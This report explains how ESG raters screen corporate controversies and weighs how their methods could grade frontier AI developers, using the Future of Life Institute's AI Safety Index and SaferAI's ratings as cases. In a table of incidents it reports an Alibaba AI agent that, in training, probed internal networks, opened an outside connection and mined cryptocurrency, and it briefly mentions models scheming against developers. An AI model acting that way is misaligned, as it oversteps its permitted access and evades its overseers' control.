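# Using ESG Controversy Screening to Grade the Conduct of AI Developers

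## What controversy screening is and why ESG raters use it

Controversy screening means collecting public reports that companies have caused harm or behaved badly, and turning those reports into a score or a warning. ESG rating providers do most of this screening. An ESG rating scores how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board, and providers sell these ratings mainly to investors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) defines an ESG rating as any opinion or score on these matters that is based on an established methodology and a defined system of ranked categories.

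A controversy is a publicly reported allegation or event in which a company appears to have caused or contributed to harm or misconduct. An ESG rater opens a case for each controversy and adds later reports on the same matter to it. A case can start from one oil spill or a series of separate discrimination lawsuits. An allegation is enough to open a case, and MSCI (2026) states that it neither fact-checks the reports it uses nor judges their merits.

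Five providers come up repeatedly in this report. MSCI, an American company best known for stock indices, gives each case a score and a coloured flag. Morningstar Sustainalytics, owned by the fund-data company Morningstar, sorts companies into categories from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, took over the ESG scores of the data company Refinitiv and counts controversies in the news, chiefly from Reuters. RepRisk, a Swiss data company, screens over 150,000 public sources a day in 30 languages and condenses the results into an index from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. ISS STOXX, whose businesses include advising shareholders on how to vote, scores alleged breaches of international norms from 1 to 10 and adds a traffic-light signal.

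ESG raters' customers are mostly professional investors. According to MSCI's *Sustainability Solutions* page, 98 of the world's 100 largest asset managers are MSCI clients. According to Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Research FAQ For Companies* (2025), investors can use the ratings to drop companies from a portfolio to satisfy a mandate, or to decide how to vote at a shareholder meeting. Some providers instead charge the company that wants the rating.

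### Why a rating can reward paperwork

ESG ratings are usually based on what companies publish about themselves, which LSEG's *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (2026) describes as the traditional approach. LSEG's core score works this way. Analysts read annual reports, sustainability reports, press releases and company websites, and convert what they find into some 220 indicators, nearly all scored either 1 or 0. For example, a company scores 1 if it has a cyber security policy, but 0 if it has none or doesn't publish it. These points add up to a score from 0 to 5 on each of twelve themes, and the overall score is a weighted sum of the theme scores.

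LSEG guards against empty disclosure by including some indicators that measure performance and by capping a company's score for a theme at 3 if it misses a key requirement. But companies also report the performance figures themselves. The theme on conduct and anti-corruption has only one performance indicator, a two-year record without corruption fines, and a company meets it by reporting that it paid none.

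*Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared the holdings of 147 American mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with those of 2,428 ordinary funds from the same financial institutions. The companies in the ESG funds had more violations of labour and environmental law, paid more in fines, and emitted more carbon per unit of revenue, yet they had higher ESG scores. The scores rose with the amount a company voluntarily disclosed and with its news coverage, but were unrelated to its compliance record. Company size may explain some of this, since big companies publish more of everything, but a buyer who took the score for a measure of behaviour would still have been misled.

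*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) measured the gap between climate disclosure and emissions performance at 200 large European firms in carbon-heavy sectors. It subtracted each firm's emissions performance from the quality of its climate disclosure, as graded by CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies. Firms in flagship stock indices had wider gaps, while firms that used more renewable energy or spent more on environmental equipment had narrower ones. The effect of index membership disappeared when LSEG's environmental score for the same firms replaced CDP's grade, so the size of the gap depends on which rater's score is used.

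They also object that the obvious remedy, looking for scandals, finds only the companies that somebody has already exposed, and finds them late. This objection applies to controversy screening, and the best-known case in the field partly supports it.

### Volkswagen before and after the diesel scandal

On 11 September 2015 Volkswagen (2015) announced that it had again ranked first among 33 car companies in the review for the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, stock indices for which the Swiss firm RobecoSAM scored companies. Volkswagen scored 91 out of 100, with full marks both for codes of conduct, compliance and anti-corruption and for climate strategy.

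A week later the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that made their emissions look lower than they were. Some 11 million cars worldwide were involved, and the chief executive resigned within days. Mondo Visione's *Volkswagen AG To Be Removed From The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices* (2015) carried the index provider's notice that the company would leave every index in the family on 6 October. According to Long Finance's *Volkswagen Downgraded To CCC*, MSCI then cut its rating from BBB to CCC, the bottom grade. Volkswagen acknowledged in its 2015 annual report that it had held top positions with Sustainalytics and others before the affair, and that its ratings had since fallen or disappeared.

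RobecoSAM's head of research, Christopher Greenwald, told Funds Europe that research has trouble uncovering "wilful deceit". That is a fair reason not to blame the analysts, but it is still a weakness of the method. Chris Guenther, whose firm SustainAbility surveyed the quality of ESG ratings, said more bluntly in Fortune (2015) that the data "can be gamed".

RepRisk's *Volkswagen's emissions cheating device scandal* (2018) argues that a record of incidents did better. In May and June 2013, RepRisk picked up reports by two non-profit groups, the International Council on Clean Transportation and Deutsche Umwelthilfe, which accused carmakers of using technical tricks to tamper with emissions data. Similar criticism followed in September 2014. The case study gives two figures for RepRisk's Volkswagen index by that month, 72 and 66, both well above 50, where RepRisk's high-risk band begins. *At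 a Glance*, a guide from FactSet, which distributes RepRisk's data, says the index peaked at 77 after the scandal broke.

The numbers support a smaller claim than the one RepRisk makes. According to FactSet, Volkswagen's index had long averaged somewhere between the 40s and the 60s, so a high reading in 2014 was a weak warning. RepRisk itself attributes that reading largely to anti-competitive practices, misleading advertising, corruption and fraud, and the emissions reports also named BMW, Renault and Toyota. The rise from 66 or 72 to 77 also looks small for one of the largest corporate frauds of the decade. RepRisk designs its index to react less to new incidents at companies with a long record, which probably helps explain the small rise. RepRisk's claim to be the only provider that flagged the risk is marketing. MSCI already ranked Volkswagen's corporate governance in the 28th percentile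 of its industry, though it did so because of the founding families' voting rights and a supervisory board that was not independent.

The comparison is still useful. Within about a year, the Dow Jones method gave Volkswagen full marks for compliance and another method put it among high-risk companies, partly for corruption and fraud. An investor who saw both results, rather than only the Dow Jones score, would have had a reason to ask questions.

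### Two opposite choices of evidence

RepRisk deliberately excludes company self-disclosure because it regards self-reported information as unreliable, especially about risks. It presents its data as a check on whether companies do what they say. LSEG's core score, by contrast, uses self-disclosure and excludes news entirely.

A company that publishes nothing and has never attracted a critical article scores close to 0 on LSEG's core scale, which is the worst result, and 0 on RepRisk's index, which is the best. LSEG scores it low because it has disclosed nothing, while RepRisk scores it well because nobody has criticized it, so neither score measures how the company behaves. Relying on outside reports prevents companies from improving their scores just by writing policies, since a policy can't remove a lawsuit from the record. But it also makes the rater depend on journalists, regulators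 and campaigners to notice problems.

### Three ways to use a controversy

Raters use this evidence in three basic ways. To see how they differ, suppose a company called Developer A trains advanced AI models, has a policy score of 80 out of 100, and has one serious case against it. The policy score is the part of a rating that depends on what a company says, publishes or commits to.

MSCI scores controversies separately from its main ESG rating. A company with several cases gets the score of its worst area, whether environment, social or governance. Under this approach, Developer A would keep its 80 and have a red or orange flag beside it. This preserves both results, but a busy reader can look at the 80 and ignore the flag.

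**Some raters deduct points for controversies.** In LSEG's "Plus" range, the controversies score lowers the core score. Morningstar Sustainalytics does something similar in its main rating, where a category 3 event typically takes 25% off the score for how well a company manages its risks, a category 4 event 25–50%, and a category 5 event half or more. If a rater applied the category 4 band to Developer A's whole policy score, it would fall from 80 to between 40 and 60. This method gives the reader a single number, but a company with excellent documents can still outscore a rival with thin documents and a clean record, even after a serious case.

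**An override or exclusion** caps a company's rating or removes the company altogether after a serious case, whatever its policy score. In the Dow Jones indices, a potentially problematic issue triggered a review of media and stakeholder reports, and a committee then decided whether the company could stay. Developer A might be capped at 30 or removed from the list. The outcome depends on where the rater sets the threshold and who decides that a case has crossed it. The rule worked as intended in Volkswagen's case, but too late to warn anyone.

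Providers combine these designs. ISS STOXX's *Corporate Rating Methodology and Research Process* describes how the firm's separate norms research feeds into its main company rating as a "stress-test of performance". Investors who buy separate scores often use them to set their own rules for excluding companies.

### Risk to the company, or harm to others

Ten years after the emissions scandal, Volkswagen's ratings still differ from one rater to another. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* lists a B from MSCI, a C+ from ISS STOXX, an A– from CDP and a "medium risk" from Sustainalytics. The ratings differ partly because they use different scales and data, and partly because they are designed to measure different things.

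| Product | What the provider sets out to measure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI Controversies | Reputational risk to the company, judged mostly by the harm in each case | Public sources that pass a vetting process |
| Morningstar Sustainalytics Controversies Research | Financial risk to the company and harm to others, as two assessments | News, civil society, regulators, company filings |
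| LSEG core ESG score | Quality of policies, systems and processes | The company's own publications |
| LSEG Plus score, risk version | The core score, adjusted for controversies and for country risk | The same, plus news and country data |
| RepRisk Index | Exposure to reputational risk from business conduct | Public sources, without company disclosure |
| ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research Methodology and Research Process* | Verified or alleged failures to respect norms of responsible business conduct | Credible allegations, and dialogue with companies and stakeholders |

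Several of these aims are unclear. MSCI wants to find companies whose reputation may suffer, but it grades most cases by the harm to people and nature, and says it does not aim to reflect financial importance directly. Sustainalytics assesses risk and impact separately and bases the category on the worse of the two, so a 4 on its own could mean serious harm to the public or to the company's finances. RepRisk describes its index both as a reflection of actual risk management and as the current level of attention from media and stakeholders. The two can differ because a famous company may manage its risks carefully and still attract a lot of attention.

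Buyers also get confused. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their study and found that 22 presented ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a stock without mentioning financial consequences. This weakens the defence that the funds only promised to manage financial risk. European law now requires providers to disclose whether a rating addresses financial risk to the company, its impact on the world, or both. *Public Statement on Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026), from the EU securities regulator ESMA, covers the transition that began on 2 July 2026 and tells anyone who republishes ratings to consult a register of permitted providers after 2 November. The law doesn't cover ratings that non-profits publish free of charge for non-commercial purposes, or controversy data that doesn't amount to a rating. A non-profit that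 grades AI companies would therefore probably not have to make this disclosure, but it should do so anyway.

A rater has to choose first between scoring risk to the company and scoring harm to others, because the choice changes which incidents matter. A copyright suit could cost an AI developer billions and injure nobody. A model that helps an anonymous fraudster rob thousands of pensioners might cost its developer nothing if no one traces the fraud back. Scoring harm to others instead of risk to the company would therefore rank the fraud above the lawsuit. Investors have good reason to want a score of company risk, but harm to others looks like the right target for a rater who acts on behalf of the public. That target limits what the rater can copy from existing ESG methods. For example, RepRisk raises its index further when a more influential outlet carries a story, which makes sense for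 measuring reputational risk but very little for measuring harm.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety policies that pose the same problem as Volkswagen's codes of conduct. These policies set out which dangerous abilities the developers will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anyone who scores these companies, as the Future of Life Institute does in its index, can quickly check whether a policy exists and what it promises. It is much harder to establish from outside whether staff ran the tests properly, or held a model back when the policy required it, and the quality of the document is weak evidence either way.

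## How AI developer ratings treat incidents now

Most ratings of AI developers still grade documents. One of the broadest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), had no separate indicator for incidents until its fourth edition, published in July 2026.

The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai; and the French developer Mistral. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies returned. Staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed.

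The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade whole domains rather than single indicators, and each reviewer decides how much an indicator should count. The Institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral lowest with 0.33, an F.

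### What the 37 indicators measure

The Future of Life Institute groups its indicators by subject. Grouping them by the kind of evidence instead shows how few concern conduct.

| Kind of evidence | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: what the company promises, signs or has set up | 10 | Four parts of the safety framework; strategy for existential safety; legal structure; quality of the whistleblowing policy; support for the EU code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a statement against superintelligence |
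| Disclosure: what the company tells others | 8 | Instructions given to its models; intended model behaviour; methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities; whistleblowing policy; reports to the G7; the Institute's survey; statements on extreme risks; serious-incident reporting |
| Safety practices, mostly as the company describes them | 11 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; trials of how far a model helps people do harm; independent review; outside testing; bug bounties; protection against removal of safeguards; watermarking; privacy; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside researchers |
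| Model behaviour in outside tests | 4 | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
| Conduct: what the company or its products have reportedly done | 4 | Major safety incidents; military use; whistleblowing track record; lobbying on AI safety laws |

Incidents could change scores on a few indicators. The one for serious-incident reporting, for example, covers some of a company's track record, and a company's own account of its safety tests is evidence of conduct if the account is true. But the Institute can't verify such accounts and has to assume that official reports are truthful. LSEG's ESG scores have the same weakness where they rely on self-reported performance figures.

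Only four indicators rest mainly on what a company or its products have reportedly done. Two cover military contracts and lobbying, which are deliberate choices that companies often announce. The other two, on incidents and whistleblowing, come closest to controversy screening because they collect reports that something went wrong.

### The indicator on major safety incidents

"Major Safety Incidents & Response" is one of nine indicators in the domain called Current Harms. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused serious harm or could have done so, and it also assesses how the company responded. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can therefore count. For its cases the Future of Life Institute drew on news reports, lawsuits, company statements and, for Mistral, a public incident database. The reviewers received this evidence:

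| Company | Reported events | Reported response | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty targets and broke into a few. Claude may also have had a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed 175–180 people. | Banned the hackers' accounts, alerted victims and authorities, and published a report. Has neither confirmed nor denied a role in the strike. | B- |
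| OpenAI | Suspects in two shootings and in the poisoning of three men, two of whom died, allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. Families sued over a 19-year-old's overdose and a 16-year-old's suicide. | Apologised after one shooting and changed its rules for alerting police. Denied responsibility for the other. | C |
| Google DeepMind | Families filed five lawsuits over harm to children from the chatbots of Character.AI, a company with ties to Google. Another suit blames Google's Gemini for a man's suicide. | The parties settled the five suits. Google says Character.AI is a separate company and that Gemini pointed the man to a crisis line. | C |
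| Meta | Court filings allege that its chief executive let minors use romantic and sexual chatbots. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties in the same case. | Called the state's account selective. | D- |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state agency named its app for collecting data beyond what users had authorised. | Gave the press no immediate answer. | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | In training, an AI agent probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. | The company's firewall flagged the activity, and its researchers described it in a paper. | C- |
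| xAI | Its Grok model made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. | Blamed users at first, then announced restrictions. Journalists found that the standalone Grok app still made such images. | F |
| DeepSeek | Left a database with over a million records open to anyone. Also suffered a cyberattack. | Closed the database within about half an hour, but never answered the researchers who had found it. | D- |
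| Mistral | Hackers stole 450 repositories of code and training data. | Confirmed a breach, but said that core systems and user data were unaffected. | F |

These events differ in kind and size. Mistral was the victim of a theft, while xAI's own product generated the images. Alibaba's agent acted without instructions during training and apparently hurt nobody. The Minab case rests on press reports about a military system that contains Claude, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the US military is still investigating. The indicator has no field for severity or for the company's role, so each reviewer has to judge both alone.

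The strength of the evidence also varies. Meta's $375 million penalty is weak evidence about its AI, although it looks like the firmest item because it came from a jury. The verdict concerned the safety of Meta's platforms in general, and Meta had asked the judge before the trial to exclude any mention of AI chatbots.

One OpenAI case provides much better evidence of conduct. Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations as an imminent risk and recommended telling the police. The company allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account, eight months before the attack. The suspect then opened another account and continued planning. If the reports are right, people at OpenAI were warned and made a decision, whereas a harmful chatbot answer on its own doesn't show whether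 anyone was careless. Yet the Institute's summary of its reviewers' comments on OpenAI mentions only the lawsuit over the 16-year-old, Adam Raine.

The evidence also contains two apparent clerical errors. The cyberattack on DeepSeek is dated January 2026, but its source is from January 2025. Alibaba's entry includes survey answers about its emergency procedures, although Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did return it and which the Institute credits elsewhere with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". A wrong date matters little in an index without a general rule for old incidents, but it would change the result if there were one.

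### How much incidents changed the grades

According to the Future of Life Institute, documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. The grades of Google DeepMind and xAI support this. Their models had the same average scores on three of the four benchmark sets (0.87, 0.77 and 0.57), and xAI's scored higher on the fourth, but Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. Reviewers specifically criticised the Grok images. Incidents may not explain the whole gap, since Google watermarks AI-generated text and images, while the Institute found no watermarking at xAI.

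A better grade for Current Harms doesn't mean a cleaner record. OpenAI got a C and Mistral an F, although OpenAI's record includes several deaths in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part and Mistral's only listed incident is a theft from Mistral itself. Mistral probably got the lower grade because its model came last on all four benchmark sets. Anyone who wants to compare the companies' records has to look at the evidence behind the grades.

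Reviewers could also give credit for a good response, as when they noted that Alibaba had "properly addressed" the rogue agent. They explicitly marked down only Anthropic on military use, although the Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans. The Minab reports may explain the difference, or reviewers may have applied the indicator unevenly.

The method lets reviewers decide how much an incident affects a developer's score. Suppose Developer A, the fictional company from the previous section, would get a B, worth 3.0, in all six domains without the incident, and every reviewer gives its incident record an F. If the reviewers weigh the nine Current Harms indicators equally, the domain score falls to 2.67 and the overall score from 3.00 to 2.94. If they let the incident decide the whole domain, the overall score falls to 2.50. The Institute keeps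 individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which approach the reviewers took.

The only written standard is a scale from A to F for the whole domain. A grade of C, for instance, means "occasional moderate failures" with "serious harms mostly controlled". The scale doesn't define "moderate" or "serious", and it covers benchmark results as well as incidents.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and treating companies consistently. It also warns that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the extent of harm, because effects such as AI-associated psychosis or the erosion of independent thinking are hard to measure and to trace to one company. Companies control most of what outsiders can see, so the Institute has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one.

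### Reporting incidents and treating whistleblowers

Another indicator, in the Information Sharing domain, covers what companies tell governments, other developers and the public about serious incidents. These include large-scale misuse, near misses and cases of models scheming (roughly, deceiving their developers to pursue their own aims). The indicator's definition mentions track records, but most of the evidence consists of promises and publications.

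Anthropic has a written procedure for classifying incidents and reporting them to authorities, and it published three reports on misuse in 2025. OpenAI published nine such reports between February 2024 and February 2026, but told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk. The Institute found nothing on incident reporting by Mistral. It describes the three Chinese companies' legal duty to report incidents, but not whether any of them has done so.

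Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had done so, but it didn't name the companies or the types of incident, so the announcement is of little use to a rater.

The grades for Information Sharing were B+ for Anthropic, B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, D for xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. Readers can infer little about incidents from these grades, because they also reflect the domain's nine other indicators.

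The Index lists Anthropic's report on the hacking campaign as a harm in Current Harms and as an example of openness in Information Sharing. This is reasonable, since a rating that only lowered the company's score would encourage other developers not to disclose incidents. But a developer that never noticed such a campaign would have a clean incident record, and the Index cannot correct for that.

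Legal reporting deadlines could supply firmer evidence. California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York's requires them to do so within 72 hours. Missing a deadline would be a clear failure of conduct. The Institute shows these laws to its reviewers as background, but its evidence on incident reporting doesn't cover whether companies met the deadlines.

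The third indicator, in the Governance and Accountability domain, covers how companies have treated whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing), whether companies use legal agreements to silence former staff, and whether people have resigned over safety. The Future of Life Institute scores the written whistleblowing policies separately, on 29 points, so readers can compare those policies with companies' conduct.

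Meta's grade is the clearest example in the Index of conduct evidence correcting a policy score. Meta's policies scored 4.7 out of 10, not far behind the highest score, Anthropic's 5.7. But Meta had obtained an emergency ruling that stopped a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Reviewers counted this against Meta, which received a D+ for the domain. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their policies.

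Some of the evidence is not relevant because it does not involve a warning about AI. One Google case concerned a sales manager's sexual remarks to clients, and a judge dismissed the employee's claims. An Alibaba case from 2021 concerned a sexual assault. Both cases may still reveal something about the companies' cultures.

This indicator also has the closest thing in the Index to a decay rule, which makes past incidents count for less as time passes. Reviewers are instructed to give evidence from the last 24 months twice the weight of older cases. Alibaba's 2021 case should therefore count half as much as a new one, but it never stops counting. The major-incidents indicator has no such rule.

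Reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no record. Some saw little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. All three companies got an F for the domain, which also covers written policies and legal structure. On RepRisk's index, by contrast, a company that nobody has criticised gets the best possible score.

### What other ratings do

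The research non-profit SaferAI uses a more exact method but does not grade conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria with fixed weights. It gives the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any of them. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

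SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also used research papers and the documents that companies publish with new models. Stelling and colleagues dropped these, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a paper may describe something the company did only once. This made the comparison fairer but removed most evidence of what companies do.

xAI shows the cost. Its framework promised to share the results of safety tests, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of what their method misses. They score the promise at face value, so the broken promise didn't lower xAI's 16%. SaferAI still maintains its ratings, and according to the Future of Life Institute it updated them in July 2026, after these scores.

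AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), graded seven companies and included a category for sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities. Anthropic scored 35% in this category, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 0%. The category rewarded openness, so a company could score well after a serious incident if it described the incident fully. Stein-Perlman admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* to not feeling "great about the numbers" and called the scorecard mostly a collection of information.

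Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* announced a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, which was also last updated that month. Neither site covers events in 2026, but the Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and adds newer work to it.

The choice of evidence affects the rankings. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework described its risk modelling and monitoring in more detail. Other raters also counted published research and model documentation.

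Some trackers check whether companies kept a single promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six that hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework. This is a narrow test of conduct but a good one, because the promise is public and anyone can check whether the document exists. The test doesn't measure whether a company follows its framework.

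*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' published policies on matters such as how often they intend to test their models and who will oversee the process. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2025 version. The comparison gives no scores, but it could give a conduct rater a list of promises to check.

### What ESG screening has that these ratings lack

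Of the two, only the Index collects incidents, and only SaferAI has a formula for scoring them. ESG raters have written rules for both collecting and scoring incidents, though the rules differ between providers and not every provider has all of them.

| Element | ESG controversy screening | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written severity scale | Common; Morningstar Sustainalytics, for example, uses categories 1 to 5 | None for individual incidents; one A–F scale for the whole domain | None, since it doesn't rate incidents |
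| Rule for old incidents | Common; cases lose weight or close with time | Only for whistleblowing, where the last 24 months count double | None |
| Formula for combining conduct with policy | Some providers; Sustainalytics, for example, makes a deduction that grows with the category | None; reviewers choose their own weights | Fixed weights, but only for policy |
| Correction for press coverage | Some providers allow for company size | None, though staff follow the same search procedure for every company | None; it doesn't use news |

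## Finding incidents and checking allegations

The Future of Life Institute picks its companies first and then looks for incidents at each one. RepRisk instead searches for 28 kinds of misconduct, including child labour, local pollution and discrimination at work, and records whichever companies it finds. This adds about 100 companies a day that had no earlier incident on file. About 93% of the 300,000 companies in its data are not listed on a stock exchange.

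A rater of AI developers should search both by topic and by company name. A search for company names in headlines could miss a story about a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice, because the story may name the developer only near the end. Searching for each name separately takes little work, since there are only about nine developers to follow.

### From 2.5 million documents to one entry

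RepRisk's software collects more than 2.5 million documents a day from sources including newspapers, regulators, blogs and social media. It removes duplicates across languages and groups documents on the same matter, which leaves about 150,000. A rater who counted articles instead of events would therefore mostly be counting repeated coverage of the same events.

Machine-learning models then estimate how relevant and negative each remaining document is, and tag the companies, countries and issues in it. Analysts check the tags and write a short summary in English. They also rate the severity of the incident, the reach of the source and whether the issue is new for that company. A senior analyst approves the result before publication.

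An older brochure, RepRisk's *ESG with a risk lens and transparency*, mentions a team of more than 150 analysts, two of whom review each incident. If the models passed everything on, each analyst would face about 1,000 documents a day, so the models must discard nearly all of them before anyone reads them. This is the weak point of the process, because if the models miss an incident, nobody will know. A smaller rater who filters news with a language model should read a random sample of the rejected articles every month.

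RepRisk enters each incident once, from the most influential source that carried it. It enters the incident again under any of three conditions:

- a new development occurs;
- a more influential source picks up the story;
- the issue reappears for the same company in the same country after six weeks, which may mean that the company hasn't resolved it.

Suppose a local newspaper reports on 1 March that fraudsters used Developer A's model to deceive pensioners, and quotes a former employee who says managers ignored a warning about the accounts. A national newspaper repeats the story on 10 March, and a columnist brings it up again on 2 May without new facts. In June Developer A confirms that fraudsters used its model, and in October a regulator finds that managers did ignore the warning. These rules would produce five entries: the original report, the national story because it ran in a bigger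 newspaper, the column because it appeared more than six weeks later, and the developments in June and October. The national story and the column added nothing about what Developer A had done.

A rater who scores harm to others should therefore keep only the condition about new developments and add each development to the existing case instead of counting it as another incident. If an old story reappears, staff can check whether the harm has continued, but the reappearance itself shouldn't affect the score.

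### How Sustainalytics groups incidents

Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Methodology* (2024) groups incidents on the same topic into events, and events with a common theme into controversies. An incident is a company activity that harms people or the environment, and an analyst assigns it to one of 46 types. Later reports on the same matter join the incident in an "incident chain" and may change its scores or only add context.

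Child labour at a company's own factory, for example, goes into an event called "Employees – Human Rights". If a supplier ran the factory, the analyst adds a supply-chain tag, and the incident goes into a separate event. Someone rating AI developers could use a similar tag to separate what a developer did from what users did with its model.

Analysts score each incident from 1 to 10, once for its impact and once for the reputational risk to the company. They then give the event a category from 1 to 5. They can depart from the incident scores here, and they also consider how well the company had prepared, how it responded and whether similar incidents are becoming more common. The controversy rating is automatically the category of the worst event. In Morningstar Sustainalytics' example, a company has a category 1 event for emissions and waste, a category 3 event for land use, and no incidents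 involving energy or water, so its controversy rating for operations is 3.

Basing the controversy rating on the worst event prevents anyone from raising the rating by splitting one scandal into several entries. But it also gives a company with four category 3 events under one theme the same rating as a company with one such event.

Grouping harms into cases is harder for AI, because one product can harm many people in separate conversations. The five families who sued over Character.AI's chatbots could count as one case or five. It seems best to treat harms from the same failure in the same product as one case, and to count the number of victims towards its severity. Different failures in one product would be separate cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how xAI's Grok produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler in July 2025, shortly after an update that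 relaxed its safety filters. That should be a different case from the sexualised images that Grok made later.

A harm that continues after the company announces a fix deserves a new case, because the company has also failed to repair the problem. The images that Grok's standalone app kept making after xAI announced restrictions would qualify.

### Should a rater check what it records?

Neither RepRisk nor MSCI verifies the allegations in its data. RepRisk's analysts check that colleagues followed the rules, and the company regularly reviews its list of sources, which gives it some control over whose claims it includes.

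There are good reasons for this. No rater could investigate every accusation against 300,000 companies. A rater scoring reputational risk may not need to, because false accusations can also drive away customers. Waiting for proof can also make a rating useless as a warning. A rule that required an official finding would have kept the emissions cheating off Volkswagen's record until at least September 2015, more than two years after campaigners first raised the matter. Raters also lack a court's power to call witnesses or demand documents when judging the merits of an allegation.

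ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research* (2026) describes how the firm tries to check allegations. News analysts first decide whether a report concerns a relevant controversy. Researchers then put the allegation to the accused company and consult outside experts, such as officials, academics and campaign groups. This dialogue is mandatory for every case with an amber or red signal, and the company can comment on a draft before publication.

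ISS STOXX calls a case verified only if it confirms that the conduct breaches an international norm and that an authoritative body holds the company responsible. That body must generally have first-hand knowledge of the situation or rely on other authoritative sources, not just repeat someone else's allegation. An admission by the company can also count. ISS STOXX labels each case by its stage: complaint, under investigation, verified, or verified but under appeal.

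The label limits the score, which runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A credible but unverified allegation of a severe failure scores 8 and gets an amber signal. Scores of 9 and 10 require verification, and only a 10 gets a red signal. ISS STOXX can therefore report an allegation early without treating it as proven.

This procedure also has drawbacks. Research can take weeks, although clients get an email alert and a preliminary report on significant cases in the meantime. Companies can correct drafts before publication, but the people who made the allegations don't see them. Verification depends on an authority having examined the matter. Many AI incidents are too recent for that, and a settlement can end a lawsuit before a court decides anything, as happened with the five Character.AI suits.

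ISS STOXX's approach is still the better model for rating AI developers. The strongest argument against checking allegations is the number of cases, but that number is small for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on major incidents covered about twenty events at nine companies. A few researchers could read the original documents and contact the developer about each one.

### The review of Sustainalytics's research

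Morningstar faced a long dispute over unverified allegations after Jewish organisations accused Sustainalytics of bias against Israel. The Forward, a Jewish American news outlet, reports that Morningstar at first rejected the accusation. It changed course in 2022, when Illinois's public pension systems were about to blacklist the company.

Morningstar had the law firm White & Case investigate. According to White & Case's *Facing heat over ESG ratings, Morningstar tapped this lawyer*, the firm's 117-page report found no "pervasive or systemic bias" and no evidence that Sustainalytics's products encouraged divestment from Israel. The firm did criticise one product, the Human Rights Radar. *A Letter from Joe Mansueto and Kunal Kapoor* told customers that the Radar had sometimes used inflammatory language and had not identified its sources clearly and consistently. Morningstar discontinued the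 Radar and later that year announced that Sustainalytics would also stop using several sources, including the United Nations Human Rights Council.

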